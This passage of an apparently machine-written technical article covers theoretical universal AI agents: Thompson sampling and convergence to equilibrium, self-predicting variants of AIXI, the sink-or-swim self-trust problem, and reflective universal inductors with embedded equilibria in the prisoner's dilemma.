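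Suppose player 2 thinks there is a 99% chance that choosing tails leads to hell. Choosing tails is then worth at most 0.01, while continuing to choose heads is worth about 0.33, so player 2 keeps choosing heads. It never becomes less convinced that tails leads to hell, because the hypotheses with and without hell predict the same observations as long as it chooses heads. The true environment has positive prior probability, and both players learn to predict what they see, but they never approach an equilibrium.

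This can't happen in the known repeated games above, because each player knows the payoff of each combination of actions, even though it may wrongly fear how its opponents would respond.

### Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, so it does explore. It repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probability equal to its current posterior weight.
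2. Follow an optimal policy for that environment for a while, then return to step 1 with updated weights.

Player 2 gives 1% weight to the hypotheses without hell. Until its beliefs change, it draws one of them about once in every 100 rounds of the procedure. If the optimal policy for the drawn hypothesis chooses tails, player 2 finds out that tails doesn't lead to hell, and the hypotheses that predicted hell lose all their weight.

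Step 2 must last long enough for a plan to produce its reward. The agent continues until the remaining turns carry at most a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the reward weight that was left when it drew the environment. If $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, this takes 22 turns for $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$ and 44 turns for $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$. Over time $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards 0, so the agent commits for longer and longer.

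Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. Write $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the expected discounted reward of continuing with policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history before turn $t$, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the best achievable value. For every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \longrightarrow 0$$

This guarantee compares the agent's performance only with what it could still achieve from its current position. If hell exists and the agent enters it while exploring, every policy has value 0 from then on, so the agent counts as optimal. An agent that uses Thompson sampling may therefore ruin its future rewards and still satisfy the definition, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent may be too cautious and miss good opportunities.

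Leike and colleagues used asymptotic optimality to prove convergence to equilibrium. Suppose all the players in an unknown computable game use Thompson sampling over the class of rO-computable environments. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player's strategy is an $\varepsilon$-best response to the others tends to 1. The game need not repeat, and no player needs to know that the others exist. The strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is.

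The proof relies on Thompson sampling being rO-computable, which means that the game and the other players together form an environment in the class. Each player's expected shortfall therefore tends to 0. A shortfall can't be negative, so if its expected value is 0.001, the probability that it is 0.05 or more is at most 2%. In the same way, the probability that a given player plays an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. With finitely many players, the probability that they all do also tends to 1, and when they all do, their strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

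To show that Thompson sampling is rO-computable, Wyeth and colleagues rewrite it as a rule that gives action probabilities for each history. The history doesn't record which environment the agent drew, so the rule averages the optimal policies for all the environments, weighting each by the probability that its environment was drawn, given the actions the agent has taken since the draw.

This equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, unlike the one between players who know one another's code. The players may still be wrong about situations they never encounter, which Leike and colleagues consider unavoidable when the environment is unknown. The players also don't maximise expected reward under their own beliefs, since they sometimes act on a hypothesis they think is probably false.

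### Gaps in the 2016 proof and remaining assumptions

In 2016, Leike and colleagues showed that Bayes-optimal agents belong to the reflective class and that agents using Thompson sampling converge in unknown games. For known repeated games, they wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian agents if each agent knows the others are Bayesian.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that this part was neither fully correct nor proved. The 2016 paper did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires, and it unnecessarily assumed that agents know the others are Bayesian. It also concluded that each agent's own strategy becomes an $\varepsilon$-best response, but the later theorem shows only that the agents behave as they would in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The later paper constructs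 the class and the dominant strategy $\zeta$, and checks the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It also extends the results from two actions to any finite number and applies them to an agent that predicts its own actions.

The later paper also places stricter conditions on the prior. The 2016 paper allowed prior weights that sum to less than 1 and called the difference unimportant. It matters for Thompson sampling, because an attempt to draw an environment with such weights may never finish, and the agent then never acts. The completion method used for $\zeta$ doesn't obviously help, because it produces a complete set of forecasts, while Thompson sampling needs the weight of each environment. The oracle could complete each weight individually, but nobody has shown that the results would sum to 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore assume that the weights sum to 1 and that a machine can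 compute them to any precision. This excludes the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ but allows weights based on code length.

Neither convergence theorem gives a rate. As with the reflective predictor, the total error in a player's forecasts is limited, but errors may come arbitrarily late. Replacing the oracle with the search that converges to an oracle adds a second delay, which also has no computable bound.

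## Agents that are uncertain about their own actions

The agents described so far choose their actions and predict everything else. This division fails when the world can interfere with an agent's actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. In some rooms, radiation can flip bits in the robot's computer and make the robot misbehave.

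### Planning an action instead of predicting it

Suppose a robot can clean a radioactive room, which is worth 1, or a safe room, which is worth 0.7. In the radioactive room, flipped bits make the robot smash equipment instead half the time, which is worth 0. Going there is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should choose the safe room.

If AIXI controls the robot, it never works this out. After 100 visits to the radioactive room, its history contains about 50 turns where it cleaned and got a reward of 1, and about 50 where it smashed equipment and got 0. Its hypotheses take the actions as inputs and predict only the percepts, so the hypothesis that cleaning gives 1 and smashing gives 0 has made no errors. When AIXI evaluates another visit, it assumes it will take the best action once inside, so it still expects 1 and goes back in. Reflective AIXI plans the same way and makes the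 same mistake.

Wyeth and Marcus Hutter devised one remedy, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. On every turn, the agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past and uses them in place of the actions it performed. The robot's history then shows that it chose to clean 100 times and got nothing about half of those times, which it can attribute to the room.

The agent's hardware also matters in the Heating Up game from the first section, because too much heat from its computation destroys the prizes. Soares uses the game as an example of a problem that Hutter's framework can't represent.

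Wyeth thinks this is a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn from experience which ones produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, though the agent could still learn to predict that it will overheat. Wyeth's criticism is about practical approximations and Soares's point is about what Hutter's definitions can express, so both can be right. In Wyeth's improved version of the game, overheating disrupts the agent's decisions, as radiation does. AIXI can't learn to predict this effect because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

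### Joint AIXI

An obvious fix is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, so that the agent predicts its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and analyse it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, its forecast for the next percept is

$$M(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{M(h a_t e_t)}{M(h a_t)}$$

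where $M$ is now the universal semimeasure over sequences in which actions and percepts alternate.

AIXI adjusts the weight of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the percepts. Joint AIXI also considers how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions, so an action can be evidence about the world. For example, when the robot smashes equipment, hypotheses in which radiation is damaging its computer gain weight.

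Joint AIXI's actions may come from outside its hypothesis class. It chooses them by comparing forecasts that are only limit-computable, whereas its hypotheses are lower semicomputable. The usual convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that one of the hypotheses generates the entire history.

Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which the actions could be anything. Their example is an environment that returns each action as the next percept. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a bit stream in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, yet $M$'s forecasts of the even bits don't converge to certainty. If we read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, joint AIXI faces the same stream. The probability it gives to the whole series of percepts falls to 0. AIXI's mixture always gives that series at least the prior weight of the copying hypothesis,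 so the joint mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture.

This result concerns possible actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. Rescaling the forecasts to sum to 1 also helps, because the mixture then learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are, provided the percepts never run out. Nobody knows whether the same holds for environments that involve chance.

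Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids the failure. It uses only each joint hypothesis's percept forecasts, both to predict and to weigh the hypothesis. One of the joint hypotheses generates percepts with AIXI's mixture and actions with coin flips, so the new mixture dominates AIXI's. In their view, the new mixture gives some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory but updates those weights by causal standards.

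A reflective oracle removes the original difficulty. If we replace $M$ with the reflective predictor $\xi$, an agent that acts on $\xi$'s forecasts can itself be an oracle machine. When the environment is rO-computable too, the whole history comes from a measure in the reflective class, and the forecasts for both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. If the environment follows a computable deterministic rule, Kusum's theorem on partial rules bounds the predictor's total loss on the percepts whatever the actions are, even if they come from outside the class.

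### Choosing one action at a time

To benefit from predicting its own actions, the robot has to use those predictions when it evaluates an action. Joint AIXI instead plans as AIXI does, assuming that it will take the best action on every future turn, so it would still expect to behave well in the radioactive room.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, Self-AIXI, with the aim of making planning more efficient. Programs such as MuZero search through possible moves and then train a model to predict the moves that the search finds, which reduces the computation later searches need. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search entirely with a prediction of its own behavior.

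Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, $\psi$, predicts percepts from the history and the latest action, and the other, $\zeta$, predicts the agent's own actions. The value of taking action $a_t$ after history $h$ is

$$Q(h, a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{e_t} \sum_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \sum_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k\right] \prod_{j=t}^{m} \psi(e_j \mid h_j a_j) \prod_{j=t+1}^{m} \zeta(a_j \mid h_j)$$

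and the agent takes an action with the highest value. In AIXI's formula, a maximum stands in front of each future action. Here a sum takes its place, with each future action weighted by the probability that the agent will take it.

The agent improves by learning from its own choices. Suppose $\zeta$ gives equal probability to two actions worth 0.8 and 0.4. The agent expects 0.6 from reaching this position, but once there it takes the action worth 0.8. As this repeats, $\zeta$ gives the better action more probability, and the value of earlier actions that lead to the position rises towards 0.8. Catt and colleagues also compared simple approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

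Their main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. It requires the class of policies in $\zeta$ to contain the Self-AIXI policy. Constructing such a class is the grain of truth problem for a single agent, and they didn't do this.

### A class that contains the agent's own policy

Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with two theorems. In the first, only the policies use a reflective oracle. If $\psi$ has conditional probabilities that an ordinary machine can compute to any precision, the class of rO-computable policies contains a dominant mixture $\zeta$ and a Self-AIXI policy based on $\psi$ and $\zeta$. However, no program can list all and only the environments with such probabilities, which makes it hard to choose a $\psi$ that covers them all.

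In the second theorem, the policies and environments share one oracle, which completes actions and percepts separately. Then $\psi$ can dominate all rO-computable environments and $\zeta$ all rO-computable policies, and the resulting Self-AIXI policy is still rO-computable.

The proofs resemble the one for reflective AIXI, with $Q(h, a)$ in place of the optimal value. They are not circular, because $\zeta$ is defined first and dominates every policy that an oracle machine can carry out. These include the Self-AIXI policy, so the agent's total loss in predicting its own actions is at most a fixed number of bits.

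### One mixture or two

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses a single mixture instead. The reflective predictor $\xi$ forecasts the joint sequence of actions and percepts, and the agent chooses by

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma_i r_i \;\middle|\; h a\right]$$

The agent makes a one-step evidential choice. It optimises only its current action, treats that action as evidence about the world, and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts everything else.

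Self-AIXI seems to assume a boundary between agent and world, because it has a separate mixture for each. But with a reflective oracle, the two designs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. In one direction, a machine can use $\zeta$ to produce actions and $\psi$ to produce percepts. Its joint distribution is in the reflective class, so $\xi$ dominates it. For some constant $c > 0$ and every history $h$ of $t$ turns,

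$$\xi(h) \;\geq\; c \prod_{i=1}^{t} \zeta(a_i \mid h_i)\,\psi(e_i \mid h_i a_i)$$

In the other direction, the forecasts that $\xi$ makes for percepts define an rO-computable environment, and its forecasts for actions define an rO-computable policy. Let $w$ be the weight of that environment in $\psi$ and $\omega$ the weight of that policy in $\zeta$. Dominance then gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \psi(e_i \mid h_i a_i) \geq w \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi(e_i \mid h_i a_i), \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{t} \zeta(a_i \mid h_i) \geq \omega \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi(a_i \mid h_i)$$

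Multiplying these inequalities shows that the two separate mixtures together give $h$ a probability of at least $w\,\omega\,\xi(h)$. If $w$ and $\omega$ are both $2^{-100}$, the total loss of the separate mixtures is at most 200 bits more than that of the joint mixture, however long the history.

The boundary is therefore a starting assumption that experience can overturn. Wyeth points out that an agent can start with the boundary and more or less discover that it is part of its world, or start without it and discover that it stands outside. Without the oracle, only the first inequality has a counterpart. The argument for the second fails because the conditional forecasts of $M$ may lie outside the class of lower semicomputable environments.

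The two agents may still act differently, because an agent's choice can depend on a single forecast. A constant factor of $2^{200}$ matters little over an infinite history, but it allows almost any disagreement about one forecast.

For example, suppose an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks its copy will match its action with probability $p$, whichever action it takes, cooperating is worth $0.7p$ and defecting $0.3p + (1-p)$, so it cooperates if $p$ is above about 0.71. A joint mixture can start with a high $p$ if it gives enough weight to hypotheses in which one program controls both players, while separate mixtures may have to learn that the players' actions are connected. Wyeth expects such evidence to affect play against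 copies, perhaps with a cooperative oracle, but has not studied the question.

### Corrupted actions

Self-reflective AIXI handles the radiation correctly. After enough visits to the radioactive room, it predicts that it will smash equipment there half the time. It therefore values another visit at 0.5 and chooses the safe room, which is worth 0.7.

Wyeth describes such interference with a function $f$ that may replace the action the agent selects, depending on the history. If $f$, the policy and the environment are rO-computable, the agent learns to predict what happens on the path it follows. If $f$ also gives every action a fixed minimum chance of occurring on every turn, the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the true value, with the interference taken into account.

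The agent cannot correct for an $f$ that always swaps two actions. If it wants the first action to occur, it selects the first, and the second occurs. Hardened AIXI would learn to select the second instead. Wyeth defends the simpler agent by arguing that a decision theory should determine which action we want to occur when we have control. That is reasonable as a definition, but engineers would prefer the hardened version for a robot with crossed wires.

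### Sink or swim

Predicting its own actions can also make an agent too cautious. In an example Wyeth credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island and can easily swim there. But once in the water, it could choose to sink and drown.

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to swimming after it jumps in, it values jumping at $p$, so it jumps only if $p$ is above 0.5. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action in the water, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps.

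If $p$ is 0.4, the agent stays. Its doubt is unfounded, because in the water it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. But it never jumps, so it never observes this, and $p$ may never change. Longer plans require more confidence in each step. If the agent gives itself a 90% chance of taking each step correctly, it will attempt a six-step plan, which it gives a 53% chance of success, but not a seven-step plan, which it gives a 48% chance.

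The agent should also update on the jump. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its policy. A bold policy jumps 90% of the time and then swims, and a timid one jumps 10% of the time and then sinks. Before the update, the chance of swimming is 0.5. Conditioning on the jump raises the bold policy's weight to 0.9, so $p$ is 0.9 and the agent jumps. The formula in the original Self-AIXI paper left out this update. Wyeth and colleagues consider this a mistake and include the update in their definition, because without it Self-AIXI would follow a one-step causal decision theory.

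Catt and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out the unlucky case by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This assumption compares the agent's expected shortfall after different actions, where the shortfall is the difference between the best achievable value and the value the agent expects given its model of itself. If each turn's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the previous turn's, the expected shortfall after the worst next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes.

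We can check this condition in a version of the game with many turns. On each turn, the agent gets 0.5 for staying and 0 for jumping. After jumping, it gets 1 on every later turn if it swims and 0 if it sinks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping is worth $0.9p$, so the agent jumps only if $p$ is above 0.556. If it stays, its shortfall is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. After a jump, the shortfall would be $1-p$. The condition requires $1-p$ to be less than $0.4/0.9$, so $p$ must again be above 0.556. In this game, the theorem's condition therefore holds exactly when the agent trusts itself enough to jump.

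Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives sink or swim as an example of how it can fail.

### A theorem about self-trust, and its gap

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition, which is that the agent is nearly certain of the truth about itself and its environment. Let $\mu$ be a deterministic environment, and let $\mu^{\pi_S}$ be the distribution over histories when self-reflective AIXI acts in it. The proposed theorem states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if

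$$\xi(h) \geq (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h)$$

for every history $h$, then the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $\mu$. If rewards are discounted geometrically and there is never a tie for the best action, the policy also remains within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on later turns. Ties matter because the agent breaks them at random, and an unlikely series of choices could lower the weight of the correct hypothesis.

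The theorem is based on the idea that an agent is optimal if it knows its policy and its environment exactly and can't gain by changing any single action. An agent that is nearly certain of both should then be nearly optimal.

Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is broken and marked where it breaks. The first lemma is meant to show that $\xi$ values every first action almost as highly as an optimal planner would. Its proof expands the value of continuing with the agent's own policy turn by turn, each time treating the agent's next action as the best one available. But the agent takes the action that is best according to $\xi$, which may greatly underestimate the value of actions the agent doesn't take.

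Sink or swim shows that the gap is serious. As a simplified example, suppose the agent gives 99% weight to the correct hypothesis about the game and its own policy, and 1% to a hypothesis in which it jumps and then drowns. Let $x$ be the actual probability that it jumps. The correct hypothesis implies that the agent would swim, so the forecast probability of swimming after a jump is

$$p = \frac{0.99x}{0.99x + 0.01}$$

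Jumping is worth $p$ and staying is worth 0.5, so three policies are consistent:

| Probability of jumping | Forecast probability of swimming after a jump | Expected value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| About 0.01 | 0.5 | About 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent is 99% certain of a hypothesis that is entirely correct, but it gets only half of what it could. The correct hypothesis assigns probability 0 to jumping, so when the agent considers what would happen if it jumped, it rules that hypothesis out and is left with only the one in which it drowns. Replacing 99% with 99.9999% changes nothing in this row, so no $\delta$ is small enough.

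The choice of oracle determines which row applies. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that cooperative oracles might repair it. That suggestion makes sense because the last row would apply with a cooperative oracle. But nobody has proved that cooperative oracles exist in the usual setting, and no title in Wyeth's list of posts up to August 2026 announces a repair.

### Exploration as a repair for Self-AIXI

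*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs Self-AIXI's convergence theorem, though not the self-trust theorem, by making the agent sometimes act at random. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it chooses uniformly among all actions. If the agent's policy and environment are in the classes it considers, then with probability 1 its shortfall eventually stays below a small $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$. The proof doesn't need the "sensible off-policy" assumption.

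The random actions make every short plan probable enough for the agent to learn about. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 on every turn, so any series of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. The agent's forecasts become accurate for what it actually does, which now includes every such series. The forecast error for a series of three actions may be up to several thousand times the overall error, but it still tends to 0 because the overall error does. Discounting makes errors about much longer plans unimportant.

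Random exploration can reduce the agent's value by up to $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.02 for $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In sink or swim, the exploring agent eventually jumps by chance and then almost always swims. But it may also sink by chance, and, as with Thompson sampling, it still qualifies as near-optimal under the theorem after that.

Kim and Lee apply the same method to a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. For each action, it directly predicts the total discounted reward it will get over a fixed number of turns. This total depends on its own later actions, so AIQI also has a grain of truth problem, and a reflective oracle again solves it.

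AIQI can go wrong if it learns from another agent's behavior. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the right action on every turn, 0 if it starts correctly and then makes a mistake, and 0.2 if it starts with any other action. If AIQI observes an agent that starts correctly but completes the task only 10% of the time, it learns that a correct start has an expected reward of 0.1 and prefers the certain 0.2. AIXI would plan the whole series of correct actions and get 1.

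### Actions the agent is nearly sure it won't take

Without forced exploration, self-reflective AIXI may become almost certain of its next action, for example by reading its own source code. To compare its options, it must then condition on actions that it expects not to take. These conditional probabilities are always defined, because the reflective predictor gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth regards the case where an action's probability becomes very small as an open problem that still needs a precise statement.

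An agent may treat an improbable action of its own as evidence that something strange has happened, and so misjudge the action's value. Suppose a robot can take a short corridor worth 0.8 or a long one worth 0.6, and is almost certain that it will take the long one. If the most likely reason for taking the short corridor is that radiation has damaged its computer, then the robot expects to misbehave conditional on taking it. It might therefore value the short corridor at 0.2 and take the long one, as it predicted. The robot can make this mistake even if it knows the layout of both corridors perfectly.

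The predictor's error bounds provide little protection against errors that appear only when the agent takes a rare action. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance on each turn, a forecast that adds one bit of loss when the action occurs adds only a millionth of a bit per turn to the expected loss. With a bound of 100 bits on the total expected loss, such an error could last for 100 million turns. If the agent never takes the action, the error can last indefinitely without violating the bound.

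Soares asked what "would happen" means when it refers to an action that a deterministic agent doesn't take. One-step evidential choice always provides an answer, the forecast conditional on that action. Experience can correct this forecast if the agent sometimes takes the action, but if it never does, the forecast depends on the prior and the choice of oracle.

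## An oracle for the predictor itself: reflective universal inductors

A reflective oracle answers questions about every machine that consults it, but a predictor mainly needs to know its own forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, describes an oracle that supplies only the predictor's own forecasts. They use it to build agents that predict their own actions, and they study how several such agents interact. Two of these agents can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where Nash equilibrium requires both to defect.

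### Hypotheses about whole universes

Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's predictor $\rho$ is a weighted average of universes:

$$\rho(h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

Like self-reflective AIXI, the agent learns from its own actions as well as its percepts. After a history $h$, it predicts its next action with $\rho(a \mid h)$ and the percept that follows action $a$ with $\rho(e \mid ha)$.

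An action can affect the percept forecast in two ways. It may cause the percept, and it also shifts weight towards universes in which the agent was likely to take that action. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two universes. In one, it and another agent almost always turn left, and in the other, both almost always turn right. Neither agent affects the other, but if the first agent turns left, it can be almost sure that the other does too.

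Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection with the "degree of functional similarity". If the universe $\lambda$ combines the policy $\pi$ with the environment $\nu$, it is

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with that policy and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with that environment. In the example, all three weights are 1/2, so the degree of similarity is 1 bit. If it is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

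Similarity can also help prediction. The bound on the total prediction loss in $\lambda$ is $S(\lambda)$ bits lower than the bound for a predictor with separate beliefs. The actual loss may not be lower, because two priors with different degrees of similarity can produce identical forecasts. But the joint predictor never does worse than the separate one when the loss is averaged over universes according to the prior.

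Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* also uses a Solomonoff mixture over generators of complete histories, but it treats the agent's actions as interventions rather than as evidence, so only the world's responses change the agent's beliefs. Under this rule, an agent would learn nothing from turning left about which way the other agent turned.

### The oracle and why it exists

A machine in this framework writes a string of bits that encodes actions and percepts in turn. A query to the oracle consists of a bit $b$, a history $h$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $\rho(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$. The oracle must satisfy

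$$\rho(b \mid h) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reply } 1, \qquad \rho(b \mid h) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reply } 0$$

and may reply at random if the two are equal. The predictor $\rho$ is a mixture over all machines that can consult this same oracle, so the replies help determine the forecasts that they describe. Meulemans and colleagues call $\rho$ a reflective universal inductor.

Before writing each bit, a machine must compute a number $N$ without using the oracle, and it can then make at most $N$ oracle queries. With this limit, a suitable oracle provably exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's usual weights.

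The oracle is a fixed point, and the proof that it exists depends on the limit on queries. The earlier fixed-point proof for reflective oracles requires quantities that change continuously with the oracle's reply probabilities. Without the limit, a machine could repeat a query until the reply is 1 and then write a bit. If each reply is 1 with probability $a$, the machine eventually writes the bit with probability 1 if $a > 0$ and probability 0 if $a = 0$, so the probability of writing the bit is discontinuous at $a = 0$.

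A reflective oracle can smooth over this jump because it may assign any completed probability to a machine that never halts, but the new oracle has to use the machine's actual output probabilities. If the machine makes at most $N$ queries, it writes the bit with probability $1-(1-a)^N$, which is continuous in $a$.

The inductor $\rho$ belongs to its own hypothesis class because a single machine can draw another machine with probability equal to that machine's prior weight and then run it. If the weights sum to less than 1, the draw may never finish, but the class allows universes that stop producing bits. Since $\rho$ also dominates the class, its forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities in every universe in the class. It is not known whether each prior has only one such inductor.

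### How the two oracles differ

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for a reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What queries are about | Any machine that uses the oracle | The inductor's own forecasts |
| Queries a machine can make per bit | Unlimited | At most a number computed beforehand |
| Probability that no further bit appears | The oracle divides it between 0 and 1 | It stays missing from the forecast |
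| Hypothesis class | Completed measures, including all computable measures | Semimeasures, including all lower semicomputable ones |
| Priors of agents sharing the oracle | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Can be exact over an infinite future | Approximate, over finitely many turns |

Reflective universal inductors treat missing probability as the probability that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. Suppose an inductor gives weight 0.5 to a machine that always writes 1, 0.3 to one that always writes 0, and 0.2 to one that never writes anything. It forecasts 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the universe ceases to exist. If a 1 appears, the machine that never writes anything loses all its weight.

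A reflective oracle might instead complete the silent machine as if it always wrote 1. The forecast for 1 is then 0.7, and after any number of 1s the silent machine still has a weight of about 0.29. This doesn't affect the convergence theorem, but it lets the machine influence the forecasts without ever writing a bit.

The limit on queries affects planning. An agent can estimate the value of a plan for the next $k$ turns to within a given margin with a fixed number of queries, but finding the exact value may take infinitely many. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use agents that plan further ahead and more precisely as time passes.

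Wyeth, who wasn't involved in the work, places the new inductor about halfway between reflective Solomonoff induction and logical induction. A logical inductor is computable, but it also chooses its forecasts as a fixed point, accounting for how imaginary traders react to them.

The Google team came to the subject from research on multi-agent learning. One member lists as influences Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, Kalai and Lehrer's game theory, Leike's work on reflective oracles, and the group's own experiments with systems that predict their own actions. The team and Wyeth independently thought of a joint predictor whose class contains the true universe.

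### Equilibria when a choice is evidence

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the other players' strategies stay the same. An embedded agent instead uses the forecast $\rho(e \mid ha)$, so its beliefs about what the others are doing can depend on its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent responds optimally to its own forecasts and those forecasts are correct about everything that happens. The forecasts may still be wrong about actions the agents never take.

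In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players cooperate. Defection then has probability 0, so we use a limit to define what a player expects if it defects. We start with beliefs under which both cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$, then let $\epsilon$ shrink to 0. However small $\epsilon$ is, a player who defects is certain that the other defects too. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

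Mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium, for example if each player believes that, whatever it does, the other will defect. But an outcome in which only one player defects can't be one, because the cooperator gets 0 and knows that defecting would give it at least 1.

An embedded equilibrium also requires the players to use a shared prior $q$ over universes to evaluate actions they never take. This prior can encode known similarities between players, such as genetic kinship or running the same program. If the other players keep to their actual strategies under $q$, a Nash equilibrium meets the definition.

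Players can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium even when $q$ contains no similarity between them. Suppose that under $q$ the two players choose independently and each cooperates with probability 0.4. If both actually cooperate, each gets 2. Defecting then has probability 0 in the actual universe, so a player evaluates it using $q$ and expects $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$. This is less than 2, so the player cooperates, even though it knows that the other player cooperates and that defecting would therefore give it 3.

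If each agent's predictor dominates the actual universe, agents in a repeated game eventually play an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which their forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If they also share a predictor, their behavior approaches that of an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium. When agents see different parts of the world, their private histories can act as correlated signals, so the theorem for this case uses a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

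### When similar agents cooperate

In the one-round game, let $P(C \mid C)$ and $P(C \mid D)$ be the forecast probabilities that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating is worth $2P(C \mid C)$, and defecting is worth $1 + 2P(C \mid D)$. The agent therefore cooperates if

$$P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D) > \frac{1}{2}$$

If the agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy, the difference is 1, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that have to discover the similarity. Two agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each gives prior weight $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other has exactly the same policy, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution over deterministic policies. The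 agents do have the same policy, but they don't know this.

Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. An identical policy is certain to match the agent's actions, while an independent one does so with probability $m_k$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the weight on identical policies is therefore

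$$s_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k}$$

The other player's choice will match the agent's if their policies are identical, but the agent's choice is not evidence about the other's if the policies are independent. Cooperating therefore raises the forecast probability that the other cooperates by exactly $s_k$, and the agent cooperates once $s_k$ exceeds 1/2.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.2$. Against a defector, a tenth of the policies defect forever. Of the others, half of those still defecting switch to cooperation each round.

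| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Weight on identical policies | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

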